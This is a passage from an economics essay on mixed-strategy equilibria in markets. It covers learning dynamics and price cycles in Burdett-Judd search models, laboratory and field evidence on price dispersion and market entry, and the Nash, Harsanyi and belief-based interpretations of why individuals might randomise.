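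The asymmetric equilibrium is no more stable than the mixed one. Wright supposes that the share of people who accept money grows whenever they are better off, on average, than those who refuse it, and that this happens slowly compared with trade. Money then takes over if more than 40% of people accept it at the start, and dies out if fewer do. Even a starting share of 30%, which is well above y, is too low. Money is more likely to take over when barter is difficult and there isn't too much money.

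Under trial and error, people respond only to current payoffs. Iijima and Oyama's *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* studies people who look ahead. In one of its examples, a safe action has a fixed payoff, say 0.4, and a second action has a payoff equal to the share of the population that chooses it. Under trial and error, everyone ends up choosing the second action only if more than 40% start with it.

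In Iijima and Oyama's model, newcomers gradually replace the existing population. Each newcomer sees roughly what share of the population takes each action, then commits to one action for life. If newcomers are patient, the population is large and their observations are nearly accurate, the only equilibrium is for every newcomer to choose the action that would be best if all shares from 0 to 100% were equally likely. Here the second action would pay 0.5 on average, so the population moves to it from any starting point. Iijima and Oyama don't apply this result to Kiyotaki and Wright's model, but it suggests that a patient population may be able to leave a bad equilibrium that trial and error would preserve.

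### Price setting

One might expect dispersed prices to pass the adjustment test, because undercutting looks like crowding. In one example of Burdett and Judd's market, half of the buyers get one quotation and half get two. There are 100 buyers per firm and production is free. Prices run from 33p to £1, and every firm makes £50.

Suppose prices are in whole pence and one firm in fifty raises its price from 40p to 80p. Of each firm's 100 customers who compare prices, two now have a rival quotation of 80p instead of 40p.

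| Price | Extra sales | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40p | 0 | 0 |
| 40p | 1 | £0.40 |
| 60p | 2 | £1.20 |
| 79p | 2 | £1.58 |
| 80p | 1 | £0.80 |
| Above 80p | 0 | 0 |

Firms at 40p and 80p gain one sale, not two, because they share ties equally. The move to 80p has made 80p more profitable than 40p, whereas in the road game, switching to a road makes it less attractive. Firms just below 80p gain the most, so the others now want to charge about 79p.

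Hopkins and Seymour (2002), in *The Stability of Price Dispersion under Seller and Consumer Learning*, found which mixtures of buyers have this effect. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2021), in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, restate the condition in terms of the percentage by which sales rise at each step from the most expensive firm to the cheapest. If that percentage keeps growing, the dispersed equilibrium is stable under a wide class of learning rules, including several forms of imitation and reinforcement; if it keeps shrinking, the equilibrium is unstable under all of them. If it does neither, stability can depend on the rule.

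In the example, the most expensive firm sells 50 units, the median firm 100 and the cheapest 150. Sales rise by 100% from the most expensive firm to the median and by 50% from the median to the cheapest, so the equilibrium is unstable. It is unstable for any mixture of buyers who see one price and buyers who see two, because each step down the price ranking adds the same number of sales to a growing total, so the percentage increase shrinks.

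Buyers who see three prices can change this. Suppose 80% of buyers see one price, 10% see two and 10% see three. With 100 buyers per firm, the most expensive firm sells 80 units, the median firm 97.5 and the cheapest 130. Sales rise by 22% at the first step and 33% at the second, and the equilibrium is stable. The cheapest firm now gains many sales, and the most expensive loses few because most buyers never compare prices. Hopkins and Seymour call the need for enough such buyers "sufficient ignorance". For example, if every buyer sees either one price or three, the equilibrium is stable under every rule in the class only if fewer than a quarter of buyers see three.

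### Cycles

*The dynamic instability of dispersed price equilibria* (Lahkar 2011) studies firms that move towards the most profitable price but sometimes make mistakes, in a version of Burdett and Judd's model with finitely many prices. All the dispersed equilibria are unstable. Instability alone doesn't determine where prices go instead, but in simulations they settle into a cycle that repeats indefinitely, and the cycle remains when the gaps between the possible prices become very small.

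In the example, suppose most firms charge close to £1. Each can gain by charging slightly less than the others, so prices fall and bunch together. At about 33p, undercutting stops being worthwhile. The firm with the lowest price sells 150 units for a total of £50, and it can make the same by charging £1 to the 50 customers who have no other quotation. Some firms then raise their price to £1, and prices spread out as others follow. Once most firms charge close to £1, the undercutting starts again.

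Cason and colleagues simulate a cycle of this kind for a market in which two thirds of buyers see one price and one third see two. The median price and the spread first fall almost to their equilibrium values, then move away and circle around them. (Large enough mistakes would stop the cycle, because firms would respond too weakly to differences in profit to keep it going.)

Allison and Sacks, in *Dynamic Price Competition and Evolutionary Behavior with Search*, get price cycles in the short run from different assumptions. Their buyers see one price and can pay to learn all the others. Over time, buyers adjust the highest price they will accept without searching.

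### When buyers learn too

Burdett and Judd's buyers can adjust as well. When a letter costs 9.9p, there are two dispersed equilibria, one in which 50% of buyers send only a single letter and another in which 24.5% do. We can first test the buyers' side alone by assuming that firms always reach the right distribution of prices for the current mixture of buyers.

If 60% of buyers send one letter, a second letter saves 8.9p, which is less than it costs. More buyers stop sending it, and prices move towards £1. If 40% send one letter, a second saves 10.3p, so more buyers start sending it. This continues until only 24.5% send one letter. If the share falls further, to 20%, a second letter saves 9.3p and some buyers stop sending it.

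On this test, the equilibrium with higher prices is a tipping point, like partial acceptance of money, while the one with lower prices is stable. This would settle whether lower search costs raise or reduce prices, since they reduce prices in the stable dispersed equilibrium.

But the test assumes that firms have already found the equilibrium distribution. In both equilibria buyers see only one or two prices, so firms that learn by trial and error move away from either one. Hopkins and Seymour find that when both buyers and firms learn, the only stable outcome is Diamond's, in which every firm charges the monopoly price. Something other than trial and error must therefore sustain the lower-priced equilibrium, such as firms working out their best prices in advance.

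### Averages over a cycle

A market that never reaches equilibrium may still be close to it on average. Cason and colleagues compare this to a driver who circles a city on a ring road and whose average position is the centre, where the driver never goes. They cite theoretical work by Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins from 2009 that allows for this. If it holds, prices collected over a whole year could roughly follow the distribution that Burdett and Judd predict, even though the distribution on any particular day is different.

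Such an average is enough to predict what buyers pay if they ask one firm at a random time. It can be wrong for buyers who compare prices, because two quotations obtained on the same day come from the same phase of the cycle. In an extreme case, all firms charge the same price at any moment, and over time that price follows the equilibrium distribution. Buyers with one quotation still pay 55p on average. Buyers with two also pay 55p on average, instead of the 45p they would pay in equilibrium, and each firm makes £55 instead of £50.

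A second letter would then save nothing, so buyers would stop sending it and firms would lose their reason to undercut. In real cycles firms don't all move together, but any tendency to do so makes comparing prices on the same day less useful. Waiting may become more useful, because a patient buyer in a regular cycle can wait for the end of the price war, whereas Varian's customers can't predict when prices will be low.

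## What experiments and market data show

A symmetric equilibrium predicts how the population behaves, such as what share of firms charge less than 50p. It also predicts that each individual chooses at random, with the same probabilities as everyone else and regardless of what happened last week. A market can fit the first prediction but not the second. If 7 of 20 firms always enter a market and the other 13 never do, the number of entrants is close to the mixed equilibrium's average of 7.4, but no firm randomises.

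Both predictions are easiest to check in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the cost of a sale and the number of prices each buyer sees, and can therefore calculate the equilibrium exactly.

### Laboratory prices

Cason and Friedman (2003), in *Buyer search and price dispersion*, tested the version of Burdett and Judd's model in which each buyer sees a random number of prices. Sellers posted prices simultaneously, and each buyer saw one price with probability q and two otherwise. Cason and Friedman set q at 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and varied the search cost and the number of buyers. In the model's equilibrium, prices are very low when q is 0, very high when q is 1 and dispersed in between.

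In some treatments, prices were close to those predicted by the mixed equilibrium. But sellers who charged a high price in one period tended to do so again in the next, and different sellers' prices tended to move together. Neither pattern would appear if sellers drew their prices independently from a common distribution, as the equilibrium requires. Cason and Noussair (2004), in *A Market with Frictions in the Matching Process*, therefore describe the experiment as a clear rejection of the mixed equilibrium.

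The extreme values of q are a useful check because nobody has to randomise there. Cason and Friedman (2000), in *Customer search and market power*, report that with many buyers, prices came very close to the monopoly level if buyers saw one price and to the competitive level if they saw two, especially when computer programs played the buyers. Prices were less extreme with human buyers. Other tests of Diamond's monopoly result have also had mixed results. According to Cason and Noussair, prices in two earlier experiments settled nearer the middle of the range than the monopoly level, while in a third they came closer to the monopoly level in three runs out of four.

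Part of the gap between theory and data comes from the buyers. A person may be too annoyed to pay 99p for something worth £1, whereas a computer program will pay it. In *Costly Buyer Search in Laboratory Markets with Seller Advertising*, Cason and Datta (2008) found that prices fell below the equilibrium range and varied less than predicted with human buyers, but not with programmed ones. In an experiment by Moellers, Stuehmeier and Wenzel, buyers searched too much after seeing a low price and too little after seeing a high one.

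Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2006), in *An experimental study of price dispersion*, tested a model like Varian's, in which informed buyers go to the cheapest firm and captive buyers choose a firm for other reasons. The model makes an unusual prediction about the number of firms. Suppose 300 informed and 300 captive buyers will each pay up to £1, and the captive ones divide equally between the shops. However many shops there are, together they earn £300 on average, which is what they would get by charging £1 to the captive buyers alone. If one group of buyers pays less, the other must pay more. Going from two shops to three lowers the average price for informed buyers from 45p to 40p and raises it for captive buyers from 55p to 60p. (In the earlier example of the town with a newspaper, both prices rose because the third shop brought 100 more uninformed buyers with it.)

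Morgan and colleagues found that prices moved in the predicted directions. With more firms, informed buyers paid less and captive buyers paid more, while a larger share of informed buyers lowered prices for everybody. These results are good evidence for the model's account of competition but much weaker evidence that individual sellers randomise, since sellers who set prices by habit or by watching their rivals could produce the same changes in average prices.

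### How far prices cycled

In most of these experiments, sellers chose prices in separate rounds, which left little time for a cycle to develop. Cason, Friedman and Wagener (2005), in *The dynamics of price dispersion, or Edgeworth variations*, reexamined the 2003 data and found hints of cycles, such as more small price cuts than small price increases. But a typical run of 30 rounds had room for only one or two full cycles.

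Cason and colleagues let sellers change their prices at any moment. Their experiment had 233 participants in 39 separate markets, nearly all with six sellers. Each seller used a slider to set a price between 0 and 1.80 and watched the resulting profit change on the screen, while a computer simulated 100 buyers per seller. In 23 of the markets, sellers could also see their rivals' prices and the profit they would make at any other price, while sellers in the other 16 saw less.

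Every market was run with two mixtures of buyers. In the first, 80% of buyers saw one price, 10% saw two and 10% saw three, which makes the dispersed equilibrium stable under trial and error. In the second, two thirds saw one price and one third saw two, which makes it unstable. The table compares the equilibrium with the observed prices. Each range covers three treatments that differed in how fast a seller's price could move. The spread is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

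| Market | Median price, predicted | Median price, observed | Spread, predicted | Spread, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, full information | 1.48 | 1.47–1.50 | 0.37 | 0.40–0.45 |
| Stable, limited information | 1.48 | 1.53–1.55 | 0.37 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Unstable, full information | 1.20 | 1.32–1.34 | 0.41 | 0.38–0.41 |
| Unstable, limited information | 1.20 | 1.36–1.39 | 0.41 | 0.40–0.45 |

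For the stable mixture with full information, the equilibrium predicts the median price almost exactly. For the unstable mixture, the observed median is 10% to 16% above the equilibrium value, because sellers charged very low prices less often than predicted. In the stable markets, 9% of prices were exactly at the maximum of 1.80 with full information, and up to 14% with limited information, compared with none in equilibrium.

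Prices also cycled, falling as sellers undercut one another and rising when sellers jumped to high prices. To count the cycles, Cason and colleagues plotted the spread of prices against their median and recorded how often the market crossed a fixed line in the predicted direction and in the opposite one. In the fastest full-information treatment, unstable markets crossed the line 8.3 times per 90-second period in the predicted direction and 2.0 times in the other. The corresponding counts for stable markets were 9.5 and 2.7.

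The stable markets kept cycling when they should have settled down, though their cycles were smaller than those in the unstable markets. In the same treatment, the spread at these crossings was typically 0.145 away from its average in unstable markets and 0.087 in stable ones. The cycles were about as regular in the second half of a period as in the first. They might have faded in the stable markets if the periods had lasted much longer than a minute or two.

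Nine of the markets used business people on executive MBA courses. They had 13 years of work experience on average, and nearly half had set prices in their jobs. Their median prices were no closer to equilibrium than the students', and their prices also cycled, though a little less regularly.

Individual sellers were not drawing prices from the equilibrium distribution. They changed their prices in about half of all 0.4-second intervals, often by dragging the slider along, and roughly 60% of these changes were towards the most profitable price at that moment. But 37 of the 228 sellers left their price unchanged in more than two thirds of the intervals. Even so, the middle half of sellers earned between 135 and 144 on average, which is close to the equal profits that the indifference condition requires. Sellers who changed price more often earned somewhat more, though in equilibrium the frequency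 of changes would not have affected profits.

### Who enters a market

Experiments with the entry game show a similar split between group and individual behaviour. In a series of these experiments, Amnon Rapoport and several colleagues had groups play the game repeatedly. According to Duffy and Hopkins, average entry looked remarkably like equilibrium play, but individual players' choices fitted neither the mixed equilibrium nor the pure ones. Some players seemed to randomise, while others nearly always made the same choice.

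These experiments gave players little opportunity to settle into roles. Erev and Rapoport's lasted 20 rounds, and another lasted 100 but kept changing the market capacity. Still, players in Erev and Rapoport's experiment switched between entering and staying out less often over time, which suggests some movement towards pure strategies.

Duffy and Hopkins ran nine sessions of 100 rounds, each with a fixed capacity and the same six players in every round. A player who stayed out earned $8. A lone entrant earned $10.20, two entrants earned $8.20 each, and three earned $6.20 each. In a pure equilibrium, two players always enter and four never do. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player enters with probability 0.22, so there are 1.32 entrants on average.

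The sessions differed in what players learned after each round. In three sessions they learned only their own payoff and did not know that they were playing against other people. In three others they knew the rules and learned how many players had entered. In the last three they also learned which players had entered.

Duffy and Hopkins measured how unevenly entry was divided using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all six players enter equally often and 0.67 if two of them make all the entries. Luck creates some inequality even when everyone enters with the same probability. If six players each entered independently with probability 0.22, the coefficient would average about 0.1 over 100 rounds and about 0.3 over ten.

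| What players learned | Average entrants, all rounds | Gini coefficient, all rounds | Gini coefficient, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Number of entrants | 2.2 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Each player's choice | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The players clearly did not all use the same strategy, and by the end most groups were close to having two players who always entered. When players could see who had entered, two of the three groups reached a pure equilibrium and stayed there, one from round 54 and the other from round 85. The third group held one for only seven rounds. In its last ten rounds, one player always entered, three never did, and the remaining two entered 70% and 30% of the time.

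Settling could cost players money. In the first group to settle, three players competed for the two places until one gave up. For a while, each of the three earned about $6.20 a round, when staying out would have paid $8.

Duffy and Hopkins had not expected seeing each other's choices to affect players' behavior, because in the learning theories they were testing, only payoffs and total entry affect what a player does. A plausible explanation is that a player who sees the same two people enter every time can safely stop trying to enter, while one who sees only that two people entered can't tell whether a place will be free next time. If so, sorting should be more common among airlines, which know their rivals by name, than among drivers. The experiment also had only six players, and the pressure to sort is weaker in larger markets.

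### Choosing between sellers

Cason and Noussair tested the directed-search model with 95 students in groups of five. Each group had either two sellers and three buyers or three sellers and two buyers. Each seller had one unit, worth 1,000 francs of experimental money to a buyer. The computer reshuffled the groups after each of the 50 rounds and never revealed the participants' identities.

Such small groups made it possible to distinguish the exact equilibrium from the shortcut that takes buyers' expected gains as given.

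| | Two sellers, three buyers | Three sellers, two buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the exact equilibrium | 727 | 273 |
| Price according to the shortcut | 571 | 200 |
| Average price in rounds 39–48, by session | 839 and 836 | 220 and 286 |
| Trades per round in equilibrium | 1.75 | 1.67 |
| Actual trades per round, by session | 1.62 and 1.68 | 1.68 and 1.59 |

Prices started near the middle of the range in both kinds of market and moved apart within five to ten rounds. With three sellers, one session ended near the exact prediction and the other near the shortcut. With two sellers, prices rose well above both. They also stayed unequal for longer than the theory allows. The published version, Cason and Noussair (2007), describes the differences as "slow to decay".

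If buyers had coordinated, both possible trades would have taken place in every round. The average was about 1.6 trades per round, so there is no sign of coordination. But this was a market of anonymous strangers, where the case for the symmetric equilibrium is strongest. We can't tell from this experiment whether two regular customers of two shops would learn to go to different shops.

With two sellers, trade was even lower than the equilibrium predicts. One seller had no customers 35% of the time, compared with a predicted 25%. The difference arose because the sellers charged different prices. If buyers had responded to those prices exactly as the theory says, one seller would have had no customers 36% of the time.

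This near-perfect match hides two errors by the buyers. When prices were nearly equal, each buyer should have chosen the cheaper seller 55% of the time, but buyers did so 62% of the time. When prices were far apart, they should have chosen the cheaper seller 86% of the time but did so only 69% of the time. They noticed which seller was cheaper but gave too little weight to the size of the price difference.

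The buyers' mistakes help explain the high prices. Sellers have less reason to cut prices if buyers respond weakly to large price differences, and Cason and Noussair calculate that the best price against these buyers was 791, not 727. It is less clear why buyers behaved this way with two sellers but not with three. The sellers may have colluded tacitly, although the reshuffling made that difficult. Cason and Noussair think it more likely that buyers who often failed to get the good competed harder for it.

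Individual choices also depended on the previous round. Buyers were less likely to go to the cheaper seller if many others had just done so, and sellers charged more after making a sale than after failing to make one. Since everyone was in a new group, the last round was very little help in predicting the next, and a buyer following the common mixed strategy would have ignored the last round.

### Why one day's prices are not enough

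In real markets, economists seldom know a firm's costs or how many prices its customers compared. Often they have only a list of prices from one date, and the same list can arise in different ways. Suppose the prices at 100 shops have exactly the distribution in Burdett and Judd's model. The shops may all have drawn their prices at random that morning, or each may have kept its price unchanged for ten years. They may also differ in rent, service or clientele in a way that happens to produce the same distribution.

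A second survey a month later helps show whether shops keep the same prices. If prices are fixed, the 25 cheapest shops in the first survey will still be the cheapest in the second. If every shop draws a new price each month, only about six of them will still be among the 25 cheapest.

A surveyor may need months of data to detect randomisation, because shops can randomise their prices without changing them often. If one shop in six draws a new price each month, about 22 of the 25 cheapest shops will still be among the cheapest a month later, so the market will look as if some shops are permanently cheap and others permanently expensive. After a year, about eight of the original 25 will still be among the cheapest.

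Changes in the ranking don't prove that shops randomise either. If four shops take turns to hold a weekly sale, the ranking changes every week, but anyone who knows the rota can predict which shop will be cheapest. A shop may also cut its price because its supplier did, or because it has too much stock. Customers who don't know the reasons may find all these changes equally unpredictable, which is enough for Varian's argument that they can't learn which shop to go to, even if no shop chose its price by chance.

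### Shops followed over time

Saul Lach's *Existence and Persistence of Price Dispersion* (2002) uses monthly prices of refrigerators, chicken, coffee and flour in Israeli shops. Prices differed between shops even after Lach allowed for differences in the products and the shops, and shops moved up and down the price ranking over time. He concluded that consumers could not identify shops that were consistently cheap, as in Varian's model.

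Tests of this kind usually allow for unobserved differences between shops by subtracting each shop's own average price. This removes the effect of better service on prices, but it also removes the difference between shops that are always cheap and those that are always expensive. The shops' ranking by adjusted price must then change over time, because no shop can stay below its own average forever. The method can therefore show that temporal dispersion exists, but not how important it is compared with permanent differences.

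Kaplan and Menzio (2015), in *The Morphology of Price Dispersion*, use a very large set of purchases by American households to compare what people paid for the same good in the same area and period. Prices had a standard deviation of between 19% and 36%, depending on how narrowly they define a good. Only about 10% of the variance arises because some shops are more expensive overall. The rest is split about equally between differences in the average price of a good at shops that are equally expensive overall, and differences in what customers paid for it at the same shop.

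The last part, about 45% of the variance, should include temporary sales like those in Varian's model, and may also include coupons and other discounts that only some customers use. The other 45% is harder to interpret. One shop may be cheap for coffee and expensive for milk, and another the reverse. If the shops swapped these positions every few weeks, this would be temporal dispersion too. But in a later paper, *Relative Price Dispersion* (2019), Kaplan, Menzio and two colleagues find that a sizeable part of these differences persists.

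Shops do change places in the price ranking, but less than they would if they kept drawing new prices for everything. A shop's overall price level plays a small role, which fits Varian's argument that customers would desert a shop that was always expensive. Yet customers could still learn which shop is cheap for coffee, and many apparently don't. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that some people need to buy everything in one place while others are willing to visit several shops, and that shops price individual goods to charge the first group more. If so, a shop has a reason for its pattern of prices and needn't randomise.

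Other explanations of price dispersion don't require imperfectly informed buyers. Stigler and Kindahl (1970), in *The Dispersion of Price Movements*, write that almost all prices differ between transactions "for good cost reasons", such as the size of an order or how much variation in quality the customer will tolerate. This is a change of emphasis from Stigler's 1961 article, in which he dismissed the attempt to explain all price differences this way. The cost explanation probably applies better to steel sold under contract than to identical packets of coffee.

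Firms may also differ in their customers. Compass Lexecon (2023), an economics consultancy, describes a field experiment in a market where customers can bargain with retailers. The established retailers posted high prices and offered modest discounts, while newer ones posted lower prices and some discounted aggressively. The established firms had more to lose from a price cut because they had more captive customers, who were less willing to search or bargain. This is the kind of search-based competition that Varian described, but the firms don't share a strategy because they aren't identical. Bargaining also reduced the retailers' margin on a typical customer by 27%, which is a problem for studies that use posted prices as data.

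Some real prices cycle, as they do in the laboratory. Cason and colleagues cite several studies of markets with few sellers, including petrol stations, in which prices fall slowly and then jump. The timing of decisions also seems to matter, since petrol sellers' behaviour changed significantly when Australian regulations forced them to set their prices simultaneously. If all sellers move through a price cycle together, a survey that combines prices from different days may show a lot of price dispersion even though there is almost none on any single day.

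## Whether the equilibrium gives an individual a reason to randomise

Few people in the experiments drew a fresh choice from the equilibrium distribution each time. This was not necessarily a mistake, because a mixed equilibrium doesn't give anybody a reason to do so.

The two buyers choose between seller A, who charges 50p, and seller B, who charges 60p, for a good worth £1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each buyer visits A with probability 2/3, and a visit to either seller is worth 33p on average. If the second buyer does this, the first gets the same 33p whether she always visits A, always visits B, or randomises between them with any probabilities.

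So there are two things the equilibrium fails to explain. The buyer has no reason to randomise, and a buyer who randomises anyway has no reason to use 2/3 rather than 1/2. The first buyer's 2/3 serves only to keep the second buyer indifferent, which is of no interest to the first. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, puts it from the player's side: "I have no affirmative reason to play my part." (Spiegler's banks, which strictly gain by varying their terms, are an exception because their profits aren't linear in the probabilities.)

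### Probabilities as shares of a population

Nash gave an answer to this in his 1950 doctoral thesis, but left it out of his published papers. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) quote it at length in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. Nash called it the mass-action interpretation. Each role in the game has a population of people, and chance picks one from each population whenever the game is played. They needn't understand the game, but they gather "empirical information on the relative advantages of the various pure strategies".

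Suppose the share of each population that takes each action has stopped changing. People who know from experience how well each action does will use only the best ones, so every action with a positive share must be a best reply to the shares in the other populations. This is the definition of a mixed equilibrium, with shares in place of probabilities. The 2/3 is now a share of the buyers, and no single buyer has to randomise.

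To test this on the two buyers, suppose a town has 300 residents, of whom 200 always visit A and 100 always visit B, and each day two of the residents need the good. Someone who always visits A has a 199/299 chance that the other buyer does too, and would lose about a twentieth of a penny by switching to B. Someone who always visits B would lose about a tenth of a penny by switching to A. Every resident therefore has a reason, though a very small one, to keep their habit rather than randomise.

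The reading needs some process that brings the shares to the right values and keeps them there. Jörgen Weibull's contribution to Kuhn and colleagues shows that the outcome depends on how people change their actions. If they tend to move towards actions that do better than average, including actions nobody currently uses, the population can come to rest only at an equilibrium. If they only copy one another, it can also come to rest at a point that isn't an equilibrium. For example, when all 300 drivers are on road a, there is nobody on road b to copy, although the first driver to try it would arrive in 12 seconds. Some equilibria, such as partial acceptance of money, are resting points that the population leaves after the slightest disturbance.

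Each person must also judge actions by their own payoff. Barlo and Carmona analyse a version in which everyone receives the average payoff for their role. With any finite number of people in each role, behaviour is in equilibrium exactly when the average behaviour in each role is. With a continuum, nobody can affect the average payoff, so any behaviour is an equilibrium.

Finally, the reading assumes that people can't recognise one another. In 1979 Robert Rosenthal studied players who meet a succession of opponents, and what each player knows about the next opponent matters a great deal in such a setting. If the town's residents knew each other's habits, a buyer who met a regular customer of A would go to B, and the regular would gain 50p instead of 33p by being predictable.

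A fixed habit can replace random choice only when opponents can't tell the difference. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Half of a population can always show heads and the other half tails as long as opponents are strangers, but a player known for always showing heads loses every time.

None of this helps when two village shops have only two customers, because the 2/3 cannot then be the proportion of a large population.

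### Small private differences

In *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, Harsanyi (1973) offered an answer that works even for two people. His motive, as he explained in Kuhn and colleagues, was that each player in a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many best replies, which makes the equilibrium "potentially unstable". His solution, which economists call purification, was to add small random disturbances to the payoffs, with each player seeing only their own. Almost every mixed equilibrium is then close to an equilibrium in which players don't randomise and nearly all of them would lose by switching.

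Suppose each buyer has a private reason to prefer one seller, such as a shorter walk, worth up to 5p in either direction, with every amount equally likely. If both buyers followed these preferences alone, each would visit A half the time. A's lower price would then make it worth 7.5p more than B, which is more than any private reason to prefer B, so both would want to visit A. In the symmetric equilibrium, each buyer visits A unless their private reason favours B by more than 1.4p. Each therefore visits A 64% of the time, which makes A worth 1.4p more than B before private reasons are counted, so following this rule is a buyer's best reply when the other buyer follows it.

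If the private differences are at most ε pounds, the chance of visiting A is

x = (0.3 + ε)/(0.45 + 2ε),

which approaches 2/3 as ε shrinks. From outside, the buyers seem to randomise with nearly the equilibrium probabilities. Each of them, however, knows where they are going and why. The drivers who enjoyed the view from road a to different degrees were an example with a continuum of players.

Ariel Rubinstein is the best-known critic of interpretations like this one. In *Lecture 14*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) consider a version in which players base their choices on private information that doesn't affect their payoffs, and they raise three objections. First, people usually give reasons for what they do, and it is hard to believe that deliberate choices depend on irrelevant facts. Second, the equilibrium is fragile, because if a manager's decisions depend on what the manager eats for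 breakfast, a change in the price of eggs can upset it. Third, economists who use mixed strategies in models of price competition rarely say which facts the firms' prices are supposed to depend on.

The first objection does not apply to Harsanyi's version, since the length of the walk is a good reason to choose a shop. It does apply to a related line of work, where players base their choices on signals that needn't affect their payoffs. Hosoya and Yu (2021), in *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games with Infinite Action Sets*, use signals because hardly anybody uses a randomising device in real life, and because people in a dispute are unlikely to accept a mediator's proposal that they each use one. They prove that a player with sufficiently varied private signals can approximate any mixed strategy by a fixed rule that uses only finitely many actions. A shop could therefore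 approximate Varian's price distribution by using a private signal to choose from a finite list of prices.

But an irrelevant signal only replaces the coin toss. A buyer who visits A when the last digit of a bus ticket is low is still indifferent between the sellers, and so has no reason to follow this rule. Harsanyi's disturbances do give the buyer a reason to choose one seller over the other, because they remove the indifference.

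The objection about fragility is stronger. Suppose rain makes the walk to A a penny worse for everyone. The table shows how often a buyer visits A if both buyers keep their old rule, and how often once they reach the new equilibrium.

| Largest private difference | Normal chance of visiting A | In the rain, old rule | In the rain, new equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10p | 61.5% | 57% | 60% |
| 5p | 63.6% | 54% | 62% |
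| 1p | 66.0% | 16% | 64% |
| 0.1p | 66.6% | 0% | 64% |

As buyers become more alike, purification reproduces the mixed equilibrium more closely, but a small common shock also disrupts the match more until they adjust. The shock hardly moves the equilibrium itself, so the problem is how buyers reach it. Buyers with years to learn how crowded the shops are may do so, but two strangers with only an afternoon probably won't.

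The third objection is a fair criticism of practice, but modellers can often answer it. In a version of Burdett and Judd's market, half of the buyers get one quotation, half get two, and each firm has a private unit cost between zero and 1p. A firm with a higher cost gains less from each extra sale, so it charges more. The firm with the lowest cost charges about 34p, the median firm about 50p and the firm with the highest cost £1, so a 1p difference in cost produces a price difference of about 66p.

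This makes the model easier to test, because prices should follow costs. It also means that Varian's sales, in which the ranking of firms by price changes from week to week, require costs that change too, because with permanent costs the same firms would always be cheap.

Harsanyi's approach is harder to apply when a game has several stages, because a player may see a move that should never happen in equilibrium and has to guess what it means. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, restrict such guesses by adding independent shocks to the payoffs at every possible final outcome. For markets that last many periods, their approach seems a more natural starting point than the one-shot version.

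### Probabilities as other people's beliefs

The probabilities can also be interpreted as the other players' beliefs. Each buyer chooses a seller without randomising, and the 2/3 is the other buyer's degree of belief that the choice will be A. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that, with two players, such beliefs form an equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes.

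To see how this fixes the number, suppose the first buyer thinks there is a 70% chance that the second will visit A. B is then the better choice for the first buyer, by 34p to 32.5p. The second buyer knows this, expects to have A to themselves, and goes there. But the first buyer can work that out too, and should then be certain, not 70% sure, that the second will be at A. Only a belief of exactly 2/3 leaves room for doubt. (Beliefs that put the buyers at different sellers for certain also pass the test, and correspond to the pure equilibria.)

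This explains the probabilities without requiring anyone to act on them, and it fits Rubinstein's view. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), Rubinstein argues that the conventional interpretation of "strategy" doesn't match how game theorists use the term. For Rubinstein, an equilibrium strategy describes a plan and the considerations that make it optimal.

The drawback is that the equilibrium no longer predicts much. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that it implies only that each player chooses some best reply to the equilibrium beliefs. For our two buyers, every outcome meets this condition, including both of them visiting B every day. This may not trouble Rubinstein, who doesn't regard game theory as an attempt to predict behaviour, but it should trouble an economist who wants to know how many goods will sell. In a large market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers,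 the result that 63% of the goods sell depends on where buyers actually go. Only one good would sell if every buyer considered all sellers equally likely to be crowded but they all happened to choose the one nearest the station.

Zollman also requires the beliefs to be true. This restores the prediction, but something must then make them true, such as actual coin tosses, a population with the right shares, or private differences with the right distribution. So the belief reading isn't enough on its own for market models.

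### Wanting to be unpredictable

People sometimes randomise on purpose. Osborne and Rubinstein mention tax audits, bluffing in poker and shops that offer discounts at random, but they say a mixed equilibrium doesn't capture the motive. A tax authority that audits at random wants taxpayers to know how often it does so, because the risk of an audit keeps them honest. It therefore isn't indifferent between auditing a tenth of returns and auditing none, as it would be in a mixed equilibrium.

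In matching pennies, a player randomises to hide their choice from the opponent. A player who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average, whatever the opponent knows or guesses about the strategy, whereas a player who settles on heads loses every time if the opponent works it out. Zollman reports that the poker professional Annie Duke used this reasoning against Erik Seidel, who knew her play well and adapted faster than she could. She chose the strategy that limited her worst-case loss, and won. She needed Seidel to be uncertain about her play, but gained nothing from being uncertain herself.

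*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* builds this motive into a version of Harsanyi's approach. Each of two players has a private belief about how likely the opponent is to find out their mixed strategy. Almost any mixed equilibrium is close to an equilibrium of this model in which a player with nearly any such belief strictly prefers the strategy they use.

Whether concealment matters in a market depends on the model. In directed search, each buyer would rather reveal where they are going, so that the other stays away. The same is true of two drivers choosing between two roads.

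Shops are an intermediate case. Suppose two of Varian's shops have 100 captive customers each and compete for 300 informed buyers, and no customer will pay more than £1. In equilibrium each shop takes £100 on average at any price from 25p to £1. If the rival discovers that a shop is about to charge 50p, it charges 49p, and the shop takes only £50. So a shop that offers discounts should keep them secret beforehand. But this doesn't give it a reason to offer discounts, because a shop that openly charges £1 every week still takes £100 from its captive customers, the same as it would average by randomising in secret.

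And in a large game nobody is watching. A rival has nothing to gain from learning the price of one firm in ten thousand.

### One instruction for everybody

The remaining argument starts from symmetry. Suppose you had to send the same instruction to all 300 drivers, who are identical and can't communicate. That instruction could divide them only by telling them to randomise. If you told them to take one particular road, they would all end up on it, whereas "take road a with probability 0.332" would spread them out.

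Chen and colleagues argue that assigning drivers fixed choices would need communication or a central authority, while telling each driver to use a probability of one third needs neither.

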